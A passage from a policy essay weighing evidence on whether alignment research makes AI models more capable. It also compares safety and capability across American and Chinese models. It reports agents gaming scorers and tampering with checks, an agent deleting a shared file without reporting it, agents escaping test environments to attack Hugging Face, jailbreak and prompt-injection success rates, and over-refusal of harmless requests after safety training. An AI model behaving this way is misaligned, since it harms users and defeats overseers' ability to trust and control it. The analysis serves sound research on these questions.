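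For a company selling access to a model in 2022, this was a good trade. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent of the customer requests in OpenAI's sample, while classification and question answering, which benchmarks mostly test, made up about 18 percent. But InstructGPT was not trained to refuse harmful requests, and when explicitly asked for toxic text, it produced much more than GPT-3 did. The study is good evidence that training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful, but it provides little evidence about what a model loses when it is trained to refuse.

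### The tax falls on small models

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected one set of comparisons from crowdworkers who asked for help with ordinary tasks and another from crowdworkers who tried to provoke bad behavior. They then used both sets to train models of many sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, with RLHF, and averaged each model's scores on seven benchmarks.

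The small models performed much worse after RLHF. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters performed better when the prompt included no worked examples, and about as well as before when it included a few. The trivia test was the only benchmark on which the large models departed from this pattern. RLHF also improved the programming of models that had already been trained on code. Bai and colleagues wrote that the answer to whether alignment training compromises capability "seems to be an almost-categorical no" for large models. Askell, Bai and colleagues had already found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) that milder interventions did not reduce large models' performance.

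If RLHF had taught the models new skills, they should also have improved when given worked examples. They improved only without examples, so RLHF probably did roughly what the examples do, which is to make clear what kind of answer the question calls for. A developer's customers benefit whether or not RLHF adds skills, but a country hoping for models that can do things no earlier model could do would gain less from it if it doesn't.

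The cause of the size effect is uncertain. Large models are less likely to forget old abilities when they learn new ones, which may explain the effect. But the crowdworkers had been talking to 52-billion-parameter models, so their feedback may have suited large models better than small ones.

The study also found that two goals of alignment, helpfulness and harmlessness, conflict. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did worse than chance at predicting which answers were harmless, and the reverse was also true. At an earlier stage of the project, many of the models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Larger reward models were less affected by the conflict. Making harmlessness count ten times as much reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percent in the smallest model but by only 1.5 percent in the largest.

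Rosenblatt quotes Anthropic's statement that its alignment interventions "actually enhance the capabilities of large models". The statement is fair for most of the benchmarks from 2022, but it does not cover the long reasoning tasks on which frontier models are now compared.

### Feedback from written principles

Human rankings are expensive, and crowdworkers who rate answers to harmful requests tend to rate evasive answers highly. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human ratings of harm with ratings by a model. The researchers wrote about ten principles, called a constitution. They gave harmful requests, such as how to break into a neighbor's wifi, to a model trained only to be helpful. The model answered, criticized its answer against one of the principles and rewrote it, often several times. The researchers trained a model to imitate the final versions, then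 used a form of RLHF in which a model consulted a principle to choose the less harmful of two answers. People still ranked answers for helpfulness.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human ratings of both helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic had told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. This probably favored the new models, because the method trains them to explain their objections.

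The Constitutional AI result is about preferences, and mainly about safety. The method greatly reduces the labeling needed to make a model harmless, and a model that explains why it won't help is more useful than one that repeats a stock refusal. But the experiment gives no reason to think the method makes a model better at mathematics or code.

### Rewarding each step of reasoning

The best experimental case for a negative alignment tax on a hard task comes from process supervision. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways to train a reward model for mathematics. Under outcome supervision, the reward model learns only whether the final answer is right. Under process supervision, people mark every line of the working as correct, incorrect or neutral. OpenAI's labelers marked 800,000 lines in 75,000 solutions.

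The process-supervised reward model scores a solution by multiplying together the probabilities that each line is correct. A three-line solution with a probability of 0.9 for each line scores 0.73. If one line gets 0.3 instead, the score drops to 0.24, even if the final answer looks plausible. A version of GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. It picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of 500 problems from MATH, a difficult benchmark. On recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and contest mathematics, it picked a correct solution 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for outcome supervision and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer.

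The large reward models were trained on different data, which made the comparison unfair. The team repeated it with small models trained on identical data, using the large process-supervised reward model in place of human labelers, and process supervision again performed better. Lightman and colleagues called this a negative alignment tax because process supervision rewards reasoning that people can follow and approve of, and also produces better results.

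The experiment measured success at mathematics and science problems. It did not measure the safety benefit, which is an argument about what such training should do. The team used the rewards only to choose among the model's solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. An earlier comparison on grade-school mathematics had found that the two kinds of supervision led to about the same final performance.

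### From human feedback to reasoning models

Reasoning models write out many steps of reasoning before they answer. AE Studio's staff argued in 2024 that one of the first, OpenAI's o1, was the strongest evidence yet for rewarding each step during training, but OpenAI had not said whether it trained o1 that way. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which described its training in much more detail, did not reward each step.

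DeepSeek's first version, R1-Zero, learned to reason from rewards based on fixed rules. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a program checked whether the answer matched the known one or whether the code worked, and whether the model had used the right format. DeepSeek also tried rewarding individual steps but dropped the idea. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the reasons: in general reasoning it is hard to define a step or to tell whether an intermediate one is correct, and a model that scores steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the model in training learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) gives a similar warning about step-scoring models in general, but grants that they can make learning more efficient. Labels for individual steps may not be necessary, since *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only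 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to make a model better at checking steps by rewarding it only for correct verdicts on outcomes.

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its written reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the fixes, which included a small set of readable examples, a reward for sticking to one language, and a later stage of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. Only that later stage used learned human preferences in the reward, after the model had learned to reason. The language reward slightly lowered performance, which is a small alignment tax, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

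RLHF, an alignment method, is similar in structure to the training of R1-Zero. In both, a language model writes an answer, something scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters toward higher scores. Years of RLHF probably taught developers a lot about how to run such training on large models and how it fails. In Anthropic's RLHF study, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their data, used one for training and kept the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples the two began to disagree, because the language model was learning to score well on the specific reward model it was trained with. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models in its large training runs for reasoning because of this kind of failure.

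But reinforcement learning has many uses outside alignment, and checking a sum against an answer key doesn't require a theory of human intentions. Alignment research deserves some credit for the engineering and the warning, but little for the answer-checking reward, which did the most to make these models reason.

### How much reasoning safety training costs

Since 2025 several groups have taken a model that already reasons well, trained it to refuse harmful requests, and measured how much reasoning ability it lost. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on five passes through a set of 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Each refusal followed a short, fixed line of thought in one version of the set and a long chain of reasoning in the other. They tested the model on contest mathematics, other mathematics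 problems and graduate-level science.

Training on the short refusals cut the model's harmful answers from 60.4 to 0.8 percent, but it also cut the average reasoning score from 63.4 to 32.5 percent. The underlying model had scored 40.8 percent before it was trained to reason, so ten minutes of safety training on eight chips removed more than the reasoning training had added. The long refusals lowered the reasoning score by only 7 points but left 30.8 percent of answers harmful. Another model, LIMO-32B, scored 8 points lower in science after training on the long refusals and was no safer.

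Huang and colleagues also found that the earlier reasoning training had reduced safety, raising the share of harmful answers from 16.7 to 60.4 percent. A developer that improves a model's reasoning may therefore have to restore safety the model lost in the process.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that much of the damage came from the wording of the refusals, since other models had written them. They had s1.1-7B, a smaller model from the same family, rephrase the refusals before they trained it on them. Training on one set of refusals in the original wording lowered its average reasoning score from 57.8 to 18.5 percent, while training on the rephrased version lowered it only to 48.7 percent. With rephrased versions of two other sets, it scored 42.3 and 44.1 percent. The model therefore still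 lost between 9 and 16 points. The improvement supports Anthropic's suspicion that small models got worse in 2022 partly because the feedback came from conversations with large ones. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, which suggests that some of the tax comes from training far more than necessary.

The most successful method in this group works on the training updates themselves. Each batch of safety examples implies a small change to the model's parameters, which can be written as a vector *u*, and each batch of reasoning problems implies another, *v*. If the two changes conflict, their product *u* · *v* is negative. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, then replace *u* with

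*u* − (*u* · *v* / *v* · *v*) *v*,

which removes the part of the safety update that would undo the reasoning update. If *v* is (1, 0) and *u* is (−3, 4), the corrected update is (0, 4). The safety lesson keeps its second component and loses the one that pushed against reasoning. The guarantee is only approximate, because it ignores effects that grow with the size of each update.

The table gives some of the main results. Each study used its own tests, so only the rows within a study are comparable.

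| Study and model | Safety training | Reasoning or general ability | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, s1.1-32B | Short refusals | 63.4 → 32.5 | 39.6 → 99.2 |
| Huang and colleagues, s1.1-32B | Refusals with long reasoning | 63.4 → 56.3 | 39.6 → 69.2 |
| Xie and colleagues, s1.1-7B | Short refusals, original wording | 57.8 → 18.5 | 38.3 → 99.5 |
| Xie and colleagues, s1.1-7B | Short refusals, model's own wording | 57.8 → 48.7 | 38.3 → 96.3 |
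| Sun and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model | TARS, an earlier method | 65.5 → 63.5 | 44.0 → 73.0 |
| Sun and colleagues, the same model | SAVeR² | 65.5 → 64.8 | 44.0 → 92.8 |

Sun and colleagues say their method effectively eliminates the tax, but their own figures are a little less favorable. One of the scores in the 64.8 average, on a coding test called LiveCodeBench, fell from 39.8 to 33.7 percent. The average rose slightly in models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, but the training mixed mathematics and coding problems with the safety examples, so those problems may have caused the gain. In the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3 percent.

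Alignment training can also make a model refuse more harmless requests, which reasoning benchmarks don't measure. The untreated 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7 percent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. After SAVeR² training it refused 47.7 percent, and after further training on harmless examples, 22.3 percent. Someone using the model for medicine or computer security would notice these refusals more than a one-point difference on a mathematics test.

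Other methods also show small losses. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) reports almost no decline on seven capability benchmarks. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which tests a change to the pretraining data, reports an average loss of 2 to 4 percentage points, with scores on factual knowledge and instruction following largely unchanged.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) overstates the case when it defines the safety tax as something safety training will "inevitably" impose. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) more carefully concludes that the various studies measure different things and together are a reason to test safety and usefulness side by side without assuming a loss. The large losses come from crude training on small or medium-sized open models, and a company that trains for reasoning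 and safety together can probably avoid most of them. But no method in this group gives clear evidence that teaching a model to refuse makes it reason better. A careful developer would lose or gain very little in the race by doing this work, and the Zhejiang University and Alibaba researchers behind SAVeR² have made their method public.

### What AE Studio's papers measure

The same distinctions apply to the ten papers that Rosenblatt lists as evidence that alignment has practical benefits. One of them, Step-KTO (2025), gives a model feedback on whether each step of its reasoning and its final answer are correct. By Rosenblatt's account, it significantly improved accuracy on difficult mathematics benchmarks, which is a capability result. The benefit he claims for alignment is that the reasoning becomes easier to interpret, but he cites no measurement of safety.

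A 2024 paper on multi-objective RLHF trains a range of models to balance helpfulness, harmlessness, humor and other goals, and they beat models trained with earlier methods on all of these. The results measure preference and safety. Balancing these goals better is useful, but it is not evidence that a model can solve harder problems.

The third paper, on averaging parameters to reduce the alignment tax of RLHF (2023), does measure both alignment and capability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports that the tax lowered performance on translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and that a slight loss remained even after averaging. Of these three papers, one shows a capability gain from a method whose safety value is mostly assumed, another shows better-balanced behavior, and the only one that tested for the tax directly found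 a loss of capability.

### What interpretability has contributed

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to understand how it works. In principle this could raise capability a great deal, since an engineer who understands why a model fails can fix it, but there is little sign of this so far. Rosenblatt lists one example, a technique that steers a model by adding carefully chosen patterns to its internal activity, which gives developers more precise control over what it writes. He reasonably counts this as a gain in capability because the model can follow instructions more exactly, but the technique improves control over abilities the model already has.

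At least one prominent team, led by Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind, has turned to more practical problems that researchers can test on today's models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* explains the change and cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude can tell that it is being tested as an example. Such work can make safety tests more trustworthy, but it does not make the model better at its tasks.

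Interpretability might still reduce how much capability models lose in safety training. Xie and colleagues describe a method that identifies the parameters most important for reasoning and freezes them during safety training. Other researchers have found components linked to refusal in particular models, although *EvalSafetyGap* cautions that this does not mean safety as a whole can be isolated and removed. If engineers could reliably locate both the reasoning parameters and the refusal components, they could teach a model to refuse without disturbing how it reasons. That would bring the loss close to zero, but it would not be enough to make the model more capable than it was before safety training.

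### Calling it alignment afterwards

A skeptic can accept all of these gains and still doubt that alignment research deserves the credit, because the same method can be classified as alignment or capability work. Lightman and colleagues describe process supervision as an alignment method with a negative tax. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) lists the same experiment among techniques for enhancing capability after training, with a gain of about 8 percent over outcome supervision.

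AE Studio replies that some methods, above all RLHF, clearly began as safety research. But a government cannot tell what its funding would achieve today from who invented a method and why.

A better test keeps the technique the same and changes only the goal. Anthropic's researchers did this when they used RLHF to train some models to be helpful and others to be both helpful and harmless. The purely helpful models were far easier to provoke into bad behavior, and training for harmlessness tended to make models more evasive. RLHF made large models more useful, but the safety goal reduced some of that usefulness. On this test, developers can use RLHF for several goals, and much of its commercial value comes from goals that a company with no interest in safety would also choose.

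The objection is only partly right. If alignment means making systems pursue the goals that developers *and users* intend, then following instructions is alignment, and InstructGPT is an example of alignment work making a model more useful. Advocates go wrong when they use that example to promote different work. A chatbot's popularity with its users is no evidence that research on hidden triggers would raise capability. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, also rejects the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment.

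### Whether laboratories would have found RLHF anyway

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his 2017–2020 work on RLHF against people who thought it had done more harm than good. The sides here are the reverse of those in Washington. His critics cared about safety, thought faster AI progress was bad, and blamed alignment research for it, so Christiano had reason to argue that the effect was small.

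He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", since imitating good answers worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious problems. One critic in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this baffling so soon after the success of ChatGPT, which the critic thought differed from GPT-3 in little except RLHF. The critic's best guess was that ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as an extra $10 billion of investment, by setting off a contest between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. A commenter replied that somebody else would have built it, and argued that John Schulman, whose team made ChatGPT, was a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success and would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good.

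In OpenAI's own experiment, Ouyang and colleagues compared the finished InstructGPT with a model that had gone through only step 1, imitating human answers. Contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73 percent of the time, so imitation did not work quite as well as Christiano's remark suggests, at least in 2022. But imitation had already produced a clear improvement over GPT-3, which weakens the claim that RLHF was the only thing separating GPT-3 from ChatGPT. Nobody can run the experiment that would settle the larger question, and the $10 billion figure is one person's guess.

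If Schulman's team or another would have found RLHF a year later anyway, alignment research gave the field one extra year of using it. Similarly, a new alignment method might put American models three months further ahead of Chinese ones. If product teams in both countries would have discovered it within a year anyway, that gain lasts at most a year, and less if Chinese developers copy the method sooner.

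This argument is strongest for methods with an obvious commercial use, because product teams have good reason to look for them. It is much weaker for research on hidden triggers or on models that behave well only during tests, which product teams might never take up. Public money would make the most difference in that research. But the experiments that show alignment improving performance nearly all test instruction following or problems with checkable answers, which companies would have worked on anyway.

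## What released models show about safety and capability

Unlike an experiment that changes one thing about a model, comparing released models can't isolate causes, because two companies' models differ in many ways at once. But such comparisons cover the products people use, including those of companies that reveal little about their training. If alignment and capability strongly reinforced each other, the most capable models should usually be the best behaved.

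### Which safety tests move with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared 26 chat models. They started with the models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark so that the scores had an average of 0 and the same spread. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, then gave them the weighting of the benchmarks that best separates the models. If *z*₁ is a model's rescaled score on the first benchmark and *w*₁ is that benchmark's weight, the model's capability score is

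*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂.

This one number accounts for about 71 percent of the variation in the results, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, while a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means two rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. The ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other. The team also calculated correlations with the models' training compute. The table gives a selection, in which a higher safety score always means a safer model. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into doing something it would normally refuse.

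| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33.2% | 34.2% |
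| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to bypass refusals | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study rose closely with capability, and most of these benchmarks test what a model knows or understands. Results differed on benchmarks that test what a model tends to do, where more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear and slightly easier to jailbreak. More capable models also knew more about weapons, as expected, since they know more in general.

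### Why a high correlation does not favor alignment research

The compute figures suggest that the 82 percent correlation for ETHICS does not come from moral training making models smarter. Developers spend most of the compute counted here on pretraining, before most alignment training begins, so a good safety score can't be the reason a model had more compute. The pattern also appears in base models, which have only been pretrained. Among these, TruthfulQA had a 69.7 percent correlation with capability. A larger model has learned more facts, including that some popular beliefs are false, so its "safety" score rises along with its other scores.

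Some measures mix safety with capability because of how they are calculated. Suppose one model is right 60 percent of the time and always says it is 60 percent sure, while another is right 95 percent of the time and always says it is certain. The first model's confidence matches its accuracy exactly, and the second is overconfident. Yet the second gets a better Brier score, a common measure of error in probabilities on which lower is better. It scores 0.05 and the first scores 0.24, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Ren and colleagues found that the score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy across chat models, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure that isolates how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

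Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Rosenblatt and Berg argue in the other direction, that safety work improves capability, but the same confusion helps their case whenever one number measures both. Ren and colleagues complain in particular that "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise AI systems more able than themselves, increasingly means process-based feedback and better mathematics. That description fits the process supervision experiment by Lightman and colleagues fairly well.

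The study doesn't rule out a benefit from alignment research. It compares finished models and has no data on how much each developer spent on alignment, and a rich company could buy more chips and hire more safety researchers without either causing the other. The models it compares are also small and old by current standards. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that will remain as models grow, since more compute will solve the others anyway. But progress on those problems would barely show up in a capability ranking, which is awkward for the race argument.

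### How often agents cheat

Many current models work as agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools. Reward hacking can continue during this work, for example if an agent tampers with the program that checks its results. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. It includes a test of how often 20 models cheat in this way across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent assigned to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

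OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0 to 19.5 percent. The four open-weight models cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 percent. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), models from Nvidia and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed American models cheated more often. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Small differences mean little, since the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

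GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that cheated least, is also extremely capable. On the day of the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes how three OpenAI models tried to break into a simulated company network with their cyber safeguards switched off. The network had no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before a technical fault stopped the last one, and the still older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

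However, the two orders don't always match. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so a large gain in ability came with worse behavior in that step. Neither order holds for other kinds of safety. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places on cheating, which suggests that a developer's choices matter at least as much as the general level of its technology.

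Where cheating and capability are correlated, capability may again be the cause. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. The paper's summary suggests that alignment training suppresses cheating only when the model can find an honest solution. If so, a stronger model will look more honest on any fixed set of tasks because it can solve more of them without cheating, but it may cheat again when users give it harder work.

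### When cheating looks like capability

Cheating also distorts measurements of capability. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity problems under three sets of instructions and had every attempt audited. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but only 26.1 percent of the time legitimately. Cheating inflated one model's score fivefold. Some models found published solutions online, and others read the answers from the testing system's files.

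If a developer trained such a model to be honest, its benchmark score could fall while its real ability stayed the same. The lower score would look like an alignment tax, but a customer who needed the problems solved would lose nothing and would no longer pay for answers that only looked right. This is one of the better arguments for a commercial return on alignment work, though it implies that rankings based on test scores will tend not to show that return.

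Simple instructions reduced cheating, but not reliably. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behavior and threatened automatic failure, cut cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent of attempts overall. In four models, some prompts increased cheating.

### American tests of Chinese models

The most widely quoted comparison between the two countries comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely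 as those built on the American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions, and in simulations they sent phishing emails and handed over users' login details.

The best American model was also more capable, solving over 20 percent more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. So in this sample the safer models were also the more capable ones. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". But the sample was narrow, and Hansen, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, pointed out that it left out xAI's Grok. Grok 4.7's later result in the Gray Swan test shows how much the choice of companies can affect a comparison between countries.

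CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own machines, not through the company's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. An online service can add filters that catch dangerous requests before or after the model processes them. One of the American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is also open-weight, so such filters probably don't account for the whole gap. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets it without those filters anyway.

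By July 2026 the evidence was more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and probably the strongest open-weight model at its release. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it. But it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, and it never refused to help build software exploits when no malicious purpose was stated. It also held out for less time than closed American models against attacks that an automated system tailored to it.

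In the same report, two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored within about two points of each other on all seven tests of software, science and mathematics. Yet GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI evaluated. Its developer, Z.ai, evidently did not need a more capable model to achieve better safeguards, and did not end up with a noticeably weaker one.

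### Strong models with weak refusals

A model that refuses direct requests for dangerous help can still comply when attacked. *Security Stress Test*, by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every direct request but complied with 98 to 100 percent of attempts by low-skilled attackers. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, similarly found that Moonshot's model complied with 0.3 percent of direct requests and up to 99.4 percent under attack. American models are also vulnerable. In a 2025 contest described by The Decoder, attackers got every leading laboratory's agent to break its own rules at least once, although only about 3 percent of 1.8 million attacks succeeded.

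These results are good evidence that a developer can build a strong model without making its refusals hard to bypass. They are consistent with the training experiments, in which teaching a model to refuse improved its reasoning little or not at all. They are much weaker evidence about alignment as a whole, because refusal is only one part of it. Following the user's instructions closely is another part, and a model can be well aligned in that respect even if it does the same for criminals.

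Other parts of alignment fail independently of a model's refusals. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in a joint British and American test in July 2026, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. Two weeks later, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that K3 had broken out of a cyber-testing environment, as models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had done.

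Chinese models can also be strict about some topics and lax about others. NIST found that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. The developer, or its government, wanted this censorship. It does not improve the model's score on an American safety test, and it suggests that weak safeguards against weapons requests partly reflect what developers have chosen to work on.

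A fault's effect on the race depends on whom it harms. A jailbroken model mostly harms third parties, so the paying customer has little reason to avoid it. A hijacked agent harms its own user, which should slow adoption. CAISI's 2025 evaluation offers little sign of this, since downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January of that year despite the weaknesses. But downloads don't show that banks or armies trust the models with important work, which is where Mowshowitz expects better alignment to be an advantage.

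### Whether misbehavior delays developers

If a developer loses time to misbehaving models, alignment research that prevents the misbehavior would speed up the developer's work, even if it made no model smarter. Two incidents in 2026 show how hard this effect is to establish.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI confirmed its role five days later. Staff must have spent time on the investigation and repairs, but Faisal mentions no postponed model or interrupted training run. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra and then, in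 mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra. Either might have come out sooner without the break-in, but this is an inference, and nobody outside the company can measure any delay.

Anthropic's case is better documented. In October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. As a result, the company could no longer test agents on the open web. It is unclear whether this delayed a model, since engineers can often move such tests to simulated websites and training can continue in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the following month. The effect of the government's June order that Anthropic withdraw two models is easier to measure, because anyone could count the days that customers went without them.

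The harms to users are easier to find. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An automated classifier rated 618 of them as significant, meaning that recovery was a real burden, and 121 as severe. The reports show why a customer might pay for a more reliable agent, but they can't show how common such failures are, because they are unverified complaints from people who chose to post them.

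The commercial argument holds only if alignment research saves a developer more time than it uses. As an invented example, suppose a developer faces a 30 percent chance each year of an incident that delays its next model by two months, for an expected loss of 0.6 months a year. Alignment research that halved the chance would save 0.3 months a year, so it would speed the developer up only if it used less than 0.3 months' worth of researchers and chips. If the incident caused a six-month delay, the research would save 0.9 months.

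Developers can also prevent some misbehavior with precautions that are cheaper than alignment research. When Thaman made the testing environment harder to exploit, cheating fell by 5.7 percentage points, or nearly 88 percent, and the models completed just as many tasks. A stronger barrier around OpenAI's test might likewise have kept its agents away from Hugging Face and spared the developer the lost time, without making the agents any better aligned.

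## How methods and models reach the rival country

An alignment method that makes American models more capable widens the American lead only while Chinese developers lack it. The gain can reach them through published papers, open-weight models, hiring, theft, or distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). Gan's estimate that diffusion closes about a tenth of the capability gap each month combines all these channels, which differ greatly in speed and in what they transfer.

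### American methods in Chinese technical reports

Chinese developers are fairly open about the American methods they use. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) states that DeepSeek used "the constitutional AI approach" and cites Anthropic's 2022 paper on it. For requests that a program could not check, such as creative writing, the V3 model voted on the quality of its own answers, and DeepSeek used the votes as feedback. The report credits this with significantly better results in subjective evaluations, but it gives no figure for the gain and does not compare V3 with a version trained without the method.

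DeepSeek tested how well V3 judges answers. On RewardBench, a benchmark in which a model picks the better of two answers, V3 scored 87.0, and 89.6 when it judged each pair six times and the majority choice counted. The best Claude model in the comparison scored 88.7, and the best version of GPT-4o scored 86.7. DeepSeek could therefore apply Anthropic's method with its own model as the judge and lose little accuracy.

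A month later, *DeepSeek-R1* described something closer to ordinary RLHF. DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers and another for safety on 106,000 answers labeled safe or unsafe. V3 compared the pairs, so a model still did much of the work that OpenAI had paid contractors to do. The training stage that used these reward models raised R1's scores on two benchmarks that estimate which answers people would prefer, from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard. On contest mathematics the score rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. InstructGPT had shown a similar pattern.

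The reward models produced only part of the improvement. DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking. DeepSeek also collected its preference pairs with ArenaHard's prompt format, so the training resembled the test. Still, this is the clearest published case of an American alignment method making a Chinese product more useful.

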